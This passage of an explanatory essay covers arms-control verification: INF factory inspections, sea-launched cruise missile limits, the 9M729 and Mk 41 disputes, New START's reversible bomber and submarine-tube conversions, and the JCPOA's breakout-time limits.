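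According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, then asked the Soviet side to open the canister, and it did. Two more missiles left that day without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant working out new procedures. The scanner was in use by the end of the month. The dispute shows the value of overlapping methods, because the inspectors could still weigh and measure while they had no X-ray images, and could look inside a canister up to eight times a year.

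The gate was a good place to watch because a finished large ballistic missile is too big to leave in an ordinary lorry. A cheater also cannot easily bypass the plant where workers join the first stage to the upper stages, which OTA calls a choke point. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. OTA's *Verification Technologies* (1990) put the direct cost of all American inspections under the INF Treaty at about $40 million a year.

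### The versions that the navies wanted to keep

The same approach would have worked at sea only if both navies had given up all their long-range cruise missiles. The US Navy wanted its conventional Tomahawks to attack ships and inland targets, and planned to equip 99 surface ships and about 90 submarines to fire them. The Soviet navy relied on shorter-range missiles for much of its strategy against American aircraft carriers, and most of these missiles could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

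Soviet negotiators pressed for limits on sea-launched cruise missiles during the START talks. American officials refused because they saw no acceptable way to verify such limits. *Political and technical verification issues of limitations on sea-launched cruise missiles* (Myers 1989), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, sets out the Navy's case. Senior officers argued that conventional weapons did not belong in a strategic treaty, that the missiles were too small to count with confidence, that nobody could distinguish nuclear missiles from conventional ones, and that the Soviet Union might secretly convert the conventional ones.

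The last argument applies to some missiles more than others, because some were easier to convert. OTA reported that American conventional Tomahawks were not designed to have their warheads changed and would have needed rework at a factory. Several Soviet anti-ship missiles, such as the SS-N-12 and SS-N-19, were made for both conventional and nuclear roles, and converting them covertly would have been especially simple. The only long-range Soviet missile, the SS-N-21, existed only in a nuclear version. For long-range missiles, then, the greater worry was that a permitted conventional force would preserve the factories, parts and launchers that a secret nuclear force would need.

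A future design could have made conversion much quicker. OTA describes a conventional warhead built to accept "insertable nuclear components", which a crew might add at sea. Because these parts are small and shielding can hide their radiation, even inspectors aboard the ship might not find them. An X-ray of the missile could reveal a warhead built to receive them, so OTA thought a treaty should ban convertible designs, although a ban would be far from enough on its own.

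### Ways of inspecting missiles at sea

OTA examined a hypothetical treaty that banned nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles of every range but allowed conventional ones. The agency traced the missile's path from factory to ship and looked for places where inspectors would be useful.

Missile production was hard to monitor. Factories for small missiles look like other light industry, and ordinary lorries can move the finished product. The few sites where crews attached nuclear warheads seemed more promising, but a cheater could do that work in a secret workshop on a military base or even at a civilian industrial site, though this would weaken its control over the warheads and perhaps increase the risk of accidents. In return for inspecting Soviet sites, the United States would have had to let Soviet inspectors into the naval weapons areas where it attached its own warheads. OTA expected more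 disruption and a greater loss of secrets there than at the factory gate in Utah.

To keep inspectors out of such places, each side could have sent its missiles through an inspection building on shore. Inspectors would have checked every missile for nuclear material, then fitted a tag that nobody could copy and a seal that showed any attempt to open the canister. Later they would have boarded ships to confirm that every missile on board had been through the building. In 1992, OTA judged only one type of tag to be fully developed, a paint containing reflective particles, and seals for cruise missile canisters were still at an early stage.

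A nuclear weapon contains several kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and a cheater cannot stop these atoms from giving off neutrons and gamma rays as they decay. A passive detector that picks up this radiation is small enough to carry aboard a ship. An active detector sends X-rays, gamma rays or neutrons through the missile and measures what comes out, since dense nuclear material absorbs some of the beam and may emit radiation in response. Active methods need more equipment and more cooperation from the missile's owner, so they are better suited to a building on shore than to a submarine.

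Both methods require an inspector next to the missile, and the Navy did not want foreign inspectors on its ships. For decades it had refused to confirm or deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons, partly so that its ships could visit ports in countries that objected to such weapons. It also feared that inspectors would learn how its submarines stayed quiet and where its ships were vulnerable. Supporters of limits thought these fears were exaggerated and pointed out that the United States was accepting intrusive inspections elsewhere under START.

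The more serious weakness was that inspectors could use tags and detectors only on missiles that the owner presented. A secret stockpile would never pass through the inspection building. Inspectors could ask to visit a suspicious site, but they would need at least several hours to get there, which might give the owner enough time to hide illegally stored missiles. Both governments would probably also have kept a right to refuse some visits to protect their own secrets.

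OTA concluded that monitoring could track the missiles that ships carried from day to day but could not detect secret stockpiles or small secret deployments. The United States would also have had great difficulty noticing preparations to load illegal missiles. Crews could load a ship in port within hours, though ships at sea might not be available for days or weeks. If a cheater already had a hidden stockpile, the last step of breakout, loading the missiles, would therefore have been far too fast for inspectors to detect it and a government to respond. At best, verification could force a cheater to build and hide a separate supply chain.

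Some experts considered this quite valuable. *Dispelling myths about verification of sea-launched cruise missiles*, an article by researchers at three American universities, argued that secret production and deployment would be harder than most people assumed, and proposed a total ban on nuclear versions. Myers likewise found no technological barrier to verification. He thought that whether a treaty is verifiable is a political judgment, and advised the Navy to defend the missiles on their military usefulness instead. In contrast, an article published by the Naval Submarine League argued that verification would be exceedingly difficult without a complete ban on all types and ranges.

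Myers and OTA largely agree about what inspectors could see, but they judge it by different standards. Myers asked whether verification could be "adequate", a test that allows for some undetected cheating, while OTA asked what a determined cheater could get away with. For a treaty, the important question is how many hidden missiles would be dangerous. OTA observed that a few tens of secret missiles, or even hundreds, might not be alarming while each side still had thousands of other strategic warheads. If both sides made deep cuts, the same hidden stockpile would be a much larger share of what remained.

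### Declarations instead of limits

The two governments agreed in June 1990 to leave these missiles out of START. Each would instead declare every year how many nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres it planned to deploy in each of the next five years, and neither would declare more than 880. The governments called these declarations "politically binding", meaning not legally binding. They also agreed to exchange confidential figures on nuclear versions with ranges of 300 to 600 kilometres and to put no more than one nuclear warhead on any missile.

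The cap was easy to accept because, as OTA notes, 880 was more than the United States planned to deploy, so it required no reductions and left room for growth. The cap was also about a seventh of the 6,000 warheads that START would allow under its counting rules. The promise to look for "mutually acceptable and effective methods of verification" did not specify what kind of limit those methods would verify.

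Events soon made the cap irrelevant. On 27 September 1991, a month after the failed coup against Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush ordered all tactical nuclear weapons, including the nuclear Tomahawks, off American ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced a matching withdrawal on 5 October. The two leaders had achieved in about a week, without inspections, what might have taken years to negotiate. OTA attributes Bush's decision mainly to growing concern about who controlled nuclear weapons in a disintegrating Soviet Union.

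The withdrawal moved the missiles into storage without destroying them. Either country could legally build more and could put the stored ones back on its ships, whose launchers remained in service for conventional missiles. The arrangement limited current deployment but did almost nothing to limit either country's ability to redeploy. It was tolerable because neither government had much reason to convert its ships back, and a small violation would have had modest consequences.

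### Disputes at the edges of the ban

The INF Treaty, which covered ground-launched missiles, was meant to last indefinitely, but its inspections ended as planned on 31 May 2001, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). American intelligence later concluded that Russia had begun secretly developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The United States first publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and disclosed the missile's name in 2017.

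The accusation depended on an exception in the treaty. Missiles for ships and aircraft were legal, so the treaty let each side test them on land from a fixed launcher used only for tests. Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test might have looked permissible by itself, but Coats argued that together they gave Russia a mobile missile of a banned range.

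Russia denied this. It described the missile as an upgrade of a permitted system and said that its longest flight, in September 2017, had covered less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed the missile's canister to foreign officers and journalists and attributed the extra length to a larger warhead and guidance system. American officials stayed away and objected, correctly, that seeing a canister cannot establish how far a missile flies. The short flight also proved little, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out. The flight would have shown the missile's range only if the tank was full at the start and empty at the end. But the United States had published few details of its own evidence, so outsiders had little to judge by.

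#### The Mk 41 launchers

Russia's own complaint was about Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of the American naval missile defence system. The United States had installed it in Romania and was building a second site in Poland. Aegis Ashore fires its interceptors from the Mk 41, a set of vertical launch tubes that also fires Tomahawks on American warships. Russia argued that moving the Mk 41 to land had created a launcher for banned cruise missiles. The State Department replied that the land-based system lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed to fire Tomahawks.

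Like SALT II, the treaty had a type rule for launchers, but the rule did not settle the dispute because it covered only types that had contained or fired a ground-launched missile. A Tomahawk fired from a ship is not ground-launched, so on a literal reading even hundreds of firings at sea did not make the Mk 41 a banned launcher. Russia was objecting to what the launchers in Romania could become, while the United States was describing what they were at the time, so both could have been right. Missing software is about the worst kind of difference for a verifier, because its absence can't be seen from outside and the owner can install it quickly. Missing hardware is somewhat better, provided that inspectors are allowed to look.

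In Geneva on 15 January 2019, according to press accounts cited by the Congressional Research Service, Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range if the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. The United States rejected the offer and insisted that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. It gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

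On 18 August 2019 the United States fired a conventional cruise missile from a Mk 41 launcher on an island off California, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Defense Department confirmed the type of launcher but said the system it tested was not the same as the one in Romania. The test proved that a Mk 41 on land could fire a missile of the range the treaty had banned, which supported the Russian argument about the launcher's potential. It did not prove that the Romanian site could have done so without modification, or that the United States had violated the treaty while it was in force. It also did not show how long a crew in Romania would have needed to install the missing software and equipment, which a verifier would most have wanted to know.

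## New START: bombers and submarine tubes that could be converted back

New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Under it, an argument arose over equipment that the United States had removed and could put back. This was similar to the argument over the Mk 41 launchers in Romania, which was about equipment that the United States had not installed. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010 to replace the 1991 START treaty, which had expired four months earlier. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and gave both sides seven years to meet three limits. The table compares these limits with the last figures the two governments exchanged, for September 2022. The figures come from *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), a paper by the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian experts.

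| What counted | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed nuclear bomber | 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and deployed nuclear bombers | 700 | 659 | 540 |
| Missile launchers, loaded or empty, plus all nuclear bombers | 800 | 800 | 759 |

A launcher is a silo, a submarine's launch tube or the vehicle that carries a mobile missile. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that empty launchers counted toward the limit of 800 to guard against breakout, because a party with hundreds of spare silos and tubes could have filled them soon after leaving the treaty. This mattered a good deal to Russia, which had rejected an earlier American proposal to limit only deployed warheads because each side could then have kept any number of missiles and reserve warheads.

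Under this rule, the US Navy's 14 Ohio-class submarines, with 24 tubes each, would have taken up 336 of the 800 allowed, or 42 percent. The Navy kept all 14 submarines and converted four tubes on each, which removed 56 from the count. The Air Force also removed 41 of its B-52H bombers from the count by converting them.

### How a weapon left the count

Under START, to remove a submarine's tubes from the count, a party had to take out the entire missile section or cut out the tubes along with the hull around them. To eliminate a bomber, it had to cut off the tail and wings and then cut the fuselage in two. Russia complained about the cost of these procedures, apparently one reason New START gave each party more choice.

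Under New START, a launcher stopped counting toward the treaty's limits once its owner had made it unable to use long-range ballistic missiles, and a bomber once its owner had made it unable to use nuclear weapons. The owner had to do this in a way that let the other party confirm the result, and had to give a demonstration if the result was ambiguous. However, the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) explains that the other party had no right to reject the procedure. The treaty therefore did not settle what would happen if the other party saw a conversion and was still unconvinced.

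The Protocol, a rulebook attached to the treaty, offered alternative procedures for converting a submarine tube, and the owner had to carry out only one. The owner could reduce the tube's height or diameter until it was too small for the smallest submarine missile that the owner deployed. Or the owner could remove parts needed for a launch, such as the gas generator, which produces the pressure that pushes the missile out. Either procedure leaves the tube unable to fire a missile, but removing the gas generator is easier to reverse because the owner only has to install a new one, whereas a shrunken tube has to be rebuilt.

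A party could convert a nuclear bomber by modifying its weapons bays and the attachment points under its wings, by modifying its launcher assemblies, or by using a procedure the party devised itself. Converted bombers had to be distinguishable from nuclear bombers of the same type, and the two kinds could not share a base unless the parties agreed otherwise.

For some submarines, New START dealt with reversibility by allowing repeat inspections. The Navy had already converted four other Ohio-class submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, without removing their missile compartments. START still counted each of them as 24 missiles with eight warheads apiece. New START dropped them from the count, on condition that the United States exhibit each one to Russian inspectors. Inspectors who later visited a ballistic missile submarine base and found one of the four there could check that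 it had not been converted back. They could do this six times during the treaty's ten-year life, and no more than twice for any one submarine. That averages one check every 20 months, which would have been too infrequent if the Navy had known the dates in advance, but Russia chose when to inspect, so the Navy could not count on 20 months without a check.

### What the United States removed, and what Russia could confirm

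The Navy removed the gas generators from the 56 submarine tubes and bolted the covers shut. The Congressional Research Service had expected it to remove the hatches. The B-52 conversions began by September 2015 and ended by March 2017, according to *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026), an analysis for the Nautilus Institute. Of the 41 converted aircraft, 30 are in the active fleet and 10 are in long-term storage in the Arizona desert. The Air Force lost the other in an accident.

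In a 2018 letter to the United States, which The Wall Street Journal obtained, Russia listed the changes to the bombers. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* quotes the list. Inside the aircraft, technicians removed an interconnection box and a switch that enables the nuclear weapons, mounted a plate to block the switch, took out cable connectors and capped the loose bundles of wire. An inspector in the weapons bay could see a blocked switch and capped wires, but had no way to test the electronics.

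TWZ reports that nuclear-capable B-52Hs now have a prominent antenna on each side of the rear fuselage, which the conventional aircraft lack. These antennas would have been easier to see from a satellite. Like the strakelets under SALT II, they let an observer tell one kind of bomber from another, but they do not show what a particular aircraft could be converted into.

Russia announced on 5 February 2018, the day the limits took effect, that it had met them. In the same statement it complained that it could not confirm that some Trident tubes and B-52Hs the United States had converted were no longer usable for nuclear weapons. The Foreign Ministry later gave the numbers as 56 tubes and 41 bombers. In September 2022 the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the limit. Adding back the 56 tubes and the 40 surviving bombers would have made 896, 12 percent over.

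American officials replied that the treaty did not require a conversion to be irreversible. They argued that Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes and bombers remained incapable for as long as the treaty was in force. They do not seem to have disputed that the Navy could put the tubes back into service.

In April 2018, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces examined the complaint about the tubes and at first thought that Russia probably had a point. The specialist reasoned that Russia's right to confirm the result of a conversion would mean little if Russia did not also have to be satisfied with it. A tube that could hold a missile again after some mechanical work seemed more like an empty launcher, which the treaty counted, so the United States should have poured concrete into the tubes or done something comparable. The specialist revised this assessment after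 learning that the treaty's Protocol listed acceptable procedures and let the United States choose among them. The list included removing the gas generator as well as filling part of the tube. This weakened Russia's case, though the specialist still thought it had some merit.

The American correction seems right as a reading of the treaty, but it does not settle the Russian worry, because the two governments were arguing about different dangers. The correction is a good reply if Russia feared that the Navy would secretly restore the tubes while the treaty was in force, since reversibility is tolerable as long as inspectors keep coming and can recognise a restored tube. It does not address a fear of what the Navy could do after the treaty ended, when there would be no more inspections and Russia's only protection would be the time and money needed to restore the tubes. Filling the tubes with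 concrete would have given Russia more of that protection than removing the gas generators did.

Converting a bomber is never fully irreversible if it can still drop conventional bombs. If New START had required irreversibility, the Air Force could have complied only by scrapping aircraft it wanted for conventional missions.

Russia had a smaller complaint about four silos that the United States used for training. START had counted them as training launchers, but the United States now called them "training silos" and left them out. It argued that New START counted only full-scale launchers and that these replicas could not launch anything. The argument was probably correct and was easy to demonstrate, since at least one of the bases had offered the public a tour of its silo.

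In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement, but did not issue one. In 2018 and 2019 Russian officials made settling the dispute a condition for extending the treaty beyond 2021. President Vladimir Putin later dropped Russia's conditions, and the two countries extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, two days before it was due to expire. According to the Deep Cuts Commission, the United States announced in June 2023 that the two sides had worked out additional procedures for the tubes, and that Russia could use these procedures once it returned to full implementation. The United States announced nothing comparable for the bombers.

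### From attributed warheads to actual ones

Each side could apply START's limit of 6,000 warheads without inspecting the other's missiles. It counted the other's launchers for each type of missile and multiplied by the number of warheads "attributed" to that type, usually the largest number with which the type had been tested. This extended SALT II's type rule from missiles to warheads.

The disadvantage was that a party got no credit for carrying fewer warheads. START therefore allowed "downloading", in which a party removed warheads from its missiles and then lowered the number attributed to them. It had to remove the same number from every ICBM at a base, or from every submarine missile at the bases on one ocean. This uniform rule presumably made checking easier, because a single missile with too many warheads was enough to show that something was wrong at the whole base.

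Downloading weakened the type rule because a downloaded missile could still carry its old load, so the count now depended on warheads staying off. The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 but did not define them or provide any way to verify the limit. The United States counted bomber weapons stored at bomber bases, while Russia counted no bomber weapons.

New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, and the number could differ from one missile to the next. To check it, each side could make ten short-notice inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. On arrival, the inspectors received a list of the missiles at the base and the number of warheads on each. They then picked one missile, and their hosts showed them its front end. The hosts could put covers over the warheads to protect their design, provided that the inspectors could still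 count them. (Eight further inspections a year were for sites with only non-deployed weapons.)

Ten missiles a year is a small sample. The United States has about 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos, each with one warhead. Suppose it had secretly added two warheads to each of 40 of them, and Russian inspectors had spent all ten inspections on Minuteman bases, picking missiles at random. The inspectors would have had a 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, chance of missing every overloaded missile, and so a 65 percent chance of discovering the violation within a year. The United States would have gained 80 warheads, about 5 percent of the limit. With only four overloaded missiles, the chance of discovery falls to about 10 percent, but the United States would have gained only eight warheads, probably too few to justify the effort. The calculation assumes that crews could not remove the extra warheads between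 hearing of an inspection and handing over the list, which is why the notice had to be short.

Bombers remained an exception because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its aircraft, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, even though a B-52H can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The Deep Cuts Commission estimates that counting the weapons stored at bomber bases would have put each side's total between 1,600 and 1,750.

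### The upload capacity that remained

New START did not limit or track warheads after a party took them off deployed missiles. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) estimated the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,700 were deployed, leaving some 2,000 in reserve. The treaty did not limit the number of spare missiles either, but each party had to report where its spares were and let the other inspect them.

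The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* gives enough figures to estimate roughly how many warheads the United States could load if physical capacity were the only limit. A Trident missile can carry up to eight warheads and normally carries four or five. Minuteman missiles assigned the older W78 warhead can carry three. It is unclear how many of the newer W87 warheads fit on one missile, so the Minuteman total in the table is an upper bound.

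| Force | Load under the treaty | Physical capacity | Main obstacle to filling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Minuteman III missiles | 400 warheads | up to 1,200 | some missiles need a different part to carry several warheads |
| 220 deployed Trident missiles | about 880 to 1,100 warheads | 1,760 | loading takes place submarine by submarine |
| 56 converted Trident tubes | none | 448 warheads | tubes need restoring, and the warheads would run short |
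| 46 nuclear B-52Hs | counted as one each | 920 cruise missiles | only about 500 missiles exist |
| 30 active converted B-52Hs | none | 600 cruise missiles | the same shortage |

Most of the United States' capacity to add warheads is in missiles that it never converted. The Navy has roughly 1,900 warheads for its Tridents, and filling the 220 deployed missiles would use nearly all of them without reopening any tubes. Reopening tubes would let the Navy spread the same warheads over more missiles and targets, which has some military value, but it would add little to the total. Russia's complaint about the tubes therefore concerned a fairly small part of the US capacity.

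The converted bombers have a similar problem, because the 46 that kept their nuclear role can already carry almost twice as many cruise missiles as the Air Force owns. The extra bombers would matter more as the Air Force acquires a replacement missile. It plans to buy more than 1,000, with the first due in 2027. Converting a bomber back, which takes a switch, a box and some wiring, can therefore cost much less than supplying the missiles that would make the conversion useful.

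Russia also has upload capacity. In the week the treaty expired, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, warned a Senate committee that Russia might begin a "rapid upload campaign", according to TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. She wanted to keep the limits for another year to give the United States more time to prepare.

The negotiators of 2010 knew they were leaving this capacity in place. The Congressional Research Service attributes the relaxed rules partly to better relations between the two countries and partly to 15 years of inspections under START, which had given the United States a good idea of how many missiles Russia had. By 2019 Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year, whereas the Soviet Union had once added dozens. A large secret stockpile seemed unlikely, and the negotiators cared more about openness than about preventing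 every form of evasion.

### The end of inspections

Through 2019 each side used all 18 of its yearly inspections. In 2020 the two governments agreed to suspend them because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and inspections never resumed. For a while the parties still exchanged data twice a year and sent each other about 2,000 notifications a year of changes to their forces.

The United States tried to restart inspections in the summer of 2022. Russia refused, claiming that sanctions imposed after its invasion of Ukraine kept its inspectors from travelling. American officials denied this. Russia then postponed a November meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides discussed compliance issues such as the tubes and bombers. In January 2023 the State Department reported that it could not certify Russia as complying with the treaty.

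On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty allowed withdrawal with three months' notice but had no procedure for suspension. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but promised to keep to the treaty's three limits. In June the United States withheld its own data and notifications and barred Russian inspectors.

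The American defence of the conversions depended on Russia's right to inspect them. Inspections stopped in 2020, at first by agreement and later because Russia refused them, so Russia has little ground to complain that it couldn't check the tubes in those later years. But the episode shows a weakness in relying on inspection to make up for a reversible conversion. Either party can stop inspections for reasons unrelated to the weapons, and the conversion can still be reversed after they stop.

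The loss of inspections weakened verification of the warhead limit most. The Deep Cuts Commission judged that each side could still count silos, submarine tubes, mobile launchers and bombers with high confidence using satellites alone, and so could check the ceiling of 800 reasonably well. But satellite images could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. The American government thought Russia was probably under the warhead limit in 2022, but Russia had declared 1,549 warheads against a limit of 1,550, so two more would have broken it. START's crude multiplication would have been easier to verify without inspectors, because it required only a count of launchers.

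In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump called this a good idea in October, then told The New York Times in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires." In the treaty's final days, the two sides reportedly discussed a voluntary arrangement of at least six months. The White House press secretary knew of no such agreement, and New START expired on 5 February 2026.

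### Conversion after the treaty

From that day the United States could lawfully and openly convert its bombers and submarine tubes back, which would have violated the treaty a day earlier. Russia could protect itself only by responding in time.

The Air Force estimated that converting about 30 bombers back would cost $4.5 million, or about $150,000 each. Brian Knight, an official in the B-52 programme office, called the work "relatively easy", as Albon reported in 2024, and thought the Air Force could do it during planned maintenance. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, expected most of the wiring to still be in place. He described the partial conversion as a hedge against an uncertain future. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, disputed the cost and said the Defense Department did not want to convert the bombers back. He also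 worried that the work would interrupt the B-52's other upgrades.

Congress has authorised the Air Force to reconvert the bombers once New START is no longer in force. The authority is in section 1626 of a defence act that President Joe Biden signed on 23 December 2024, more than 13 months before the treaty expired. Scappatura and Tanter read the section as leaving the decision to the administration. If the administration uses the authority, work must begin within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by 31 December 2029.

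That timetable is long for so small a job, probably more because the Air Force usually fixes its maintenance depot schedule two years ahead than because the work is difficult. A government in a hurry could presumably restore the first few aircraft much sooner. Still, Russia had more than a year's public warning that reconversion was likely to become lawful, and might have nearly four more years before the last bomber was ready. In the earlier timing condition, *N* + *C* was long enough for almost any response. Open conversion of these bombers is therefore a fairly mild danger. Upload could be worse, because Russia might learn of it only after the warheads were in place.

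The United States does not appear to have ordered any of these steps by the spring of 2026. Soon after the treaty expired, Air Force Global Strike Command told TWZ that it could restore nuclear capability to the whole B-52 fleet and put several warheads on its Minuteman missiles "if directed by the President". It would not comment on its force posture. In May 2026 the Arms Control Association still listed 20 missiles on each submarine, one warhead on each Minuteman and a partly conventional B-52 fleet. It gave the number of nuclear-capable B-52s as 46 in one place and 42 in another.

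Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March that additional launchers at sea would be "very beneficial" from his perspective. *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026) describes a budget proposal with large increases for new submarines, bombers and missiles, but mentions no money for reopening old tubes or reconverting B-52s.

On 3 March the Air Force launched a Minuteman III with two warheads from California. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026) took this as a sign that the United States was moving toward putting several warheads on each missile. That may be right, but the Air Force also flew Minuteman tests with more than one unarmed warhead while New START was in force. The test showed only that the United States has this option, which Russia already knew. To check whether the missiles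 in the silos still carry one warhead each, Russia could once have chosen a missile and counted its warheads.

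## The Iran nuclear deal: a limit on how fast conversion can happen

The treaties on bombers and missiles limited numbers of weapons, and rapid conversion made those numbers harder to verify. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran reached with six countries and the European Union in July 2015, limited the speed of conversion itself. The American side wanted at least a year's warning before Iran could have the material for a bomb, so the negotiators set limits on equipment and uranium.

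### Why enrichment is convertible

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr uses fuel with 4.5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium has about 90 percent. To raise the share, an enrichment plant spins uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so operators connect many centrifuges in cascades. The same machines can make reactor fuel or weapon material, depending mainly on how long the operator keeps enriching and how it connects the pipes.

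Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes at low enrichment levels. Natural uranium has about 140 other uranium atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 percent enrichment, the highest level the JCPOA allowed, it has 26, and at 20 percent it has four. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore removed most of the unwanted atoms. By the standard formula for separative work, the usual measure of enrichment effort, reaching 3.67 percent takes roughly 70 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts the figure for 20 percent uranium at about 90 percent.

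### Calculating a year's warning

In the debate about Iran, breakout time means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time to build the bomb itself. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, issued during the negotiations, estimated breakout time at two to three months and promised to extend it to at least one year for at least ten years. JINSA (2022), an American security think tank, later warned that if breakout time were less than two months, other governments might struggle to detect a rush to make a bomb and respond effectively.

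*Annex I* of the agreement, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), set three main limits. For 10 years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 of its first-generation IR-1 centrifuges. For 15 years, it could not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent or hold more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to that level. Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and about 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium.

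A simplified estimate of breakout time is

*T* = *W* / (*n* × *s*)

where *W* is the separative work still needed, *n* the number of centrifuges and *s* the work that each does in a year. The Washington Institute gives about 5,000 units of work for one bomb starting from natural uranium, and 0.75 to 1 unit a year for an IR-1. The table uses 1 unit and assumes that every machine runs without interruption.

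| Material at the start | Work still needed | With 19,000 centrifuges | With 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| natural uranium only | 5,000 units | 3 months | 12 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 3.67 percent, then natural uranium | about 4,100 units | 2.6 months | 10 months |
| as much 3.67 percent gas as needed | about 1,500 units | 1 month | 3.5 months |
| as much 20 percent gas as needed | about 450 units | 9 days | 1 month |

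The JCPOA allowed Iran 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas. With these, Iran would have needed 10 months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, or 13 months if each centrifuge did only 0.75 separative work units a year, so the official figure of about a year is plausible. Cutting only the centrifuges would have reduced that time to three and a half months, and cutting only the stockpile would have reduced it further. The cap on enrichment level kept Iran from accumulating uranium enriched to 20 percent. With a stockpile of that material, even 5,060 centrifuges could have produced enough for a bomb in a month.

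The limits were partly interchangeable, so negotiators could trade one against another. According to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), Washington first proposed 1,500 centrifuges and then reportedly accepted several thousand. A smaller stockpile could make up for the additional machines.

Official estimates also had to allow for broken machines, wasted material and the time needed to reconnect cascades. Before the deal, only about half of Iran's centrifuges were running, which helps explain why the official estimate was longer than the month in the table. The IR-1's performance was fairly well known from a decade of inspection reports, and the United States reportedly had its own cascade for testing its assumptions.

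### Stored centrifuges and a core filled with concrete

Iran kept 6,104 centrifuges installed, including 1,044 at its underground Fordow plant that it was not allowed to use for uranium. It had to remove the other 13,000 or so and store them, with their pipes and electrical equipment, in a hall at the Natanz enrichment plant. The IAEA monitored the hall continuously, and Iran could take machines out only to replace broken ones.

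Storing centrifuges was a reversible limit, much like removing the gas generators from American submarine tubes. It still lengthened breakout, because installing centrifuges takes time and careless work destroys them. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* reports that, during its fastest expansion, Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 in one year and 6,000 in the next. If Iran had reinstalled stored machines at a steady 6,000 a year, the breakout time in the table would have fallen from 10 months to about seven. Inspectors would have quickly noticed machines leaving the hall, but they could not have slowed the work.

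The agreement required a more permanent change at Arak, where Iran was building a heavy-water reactor. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains that the original design would have produced plutonium well suited to weapons, although breakout estimates excluded this plutonium because the reactor was unfinished. Iran had to remove the calandria, the vessel at the reactor's core, and fill its openings with concrete so that the IAEA could verify it was unusable. Iran also had to rebuild the reactor to a design that made less plutonium, send the used fuel abroad, and refrain from separating plutonium for 15 years.

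Inspectors need to confirm only once that a reactor vessel has been filled with concrete, although they still have to check that Iran hasn't replaced it. They have to keep monitoring stored centrifuges for as long as the limit lasts. Iran presumably preferred storage because it could reinstall the centrifuges if the other side broke its promises.

By June 2025 Iran again had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed, many of them advanced types, while the Arak reactor was still under construction and held no nuclear material. The concrete probably explains only part of this difference, because Iran had no plant for separating plutonium even before the deal, and enrichment was the easier route.

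### The agreement in operation

The United States and the European Union were to suspend sanctions only after the IAEA had verified Iran's key steps. The JCPOA took effect on 16 January 2016. Inspectors could visit Natanz every day, and electronic seals and enrichment monitors sent them data between visits. They were also to monitor Iran's production of rotor tubes and bellows, two essential centrifuge parts, for 20 years, and its uranium concentrate for 25 years. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of this work and of using the agency's wider inspection rights at €10.4 million a year.

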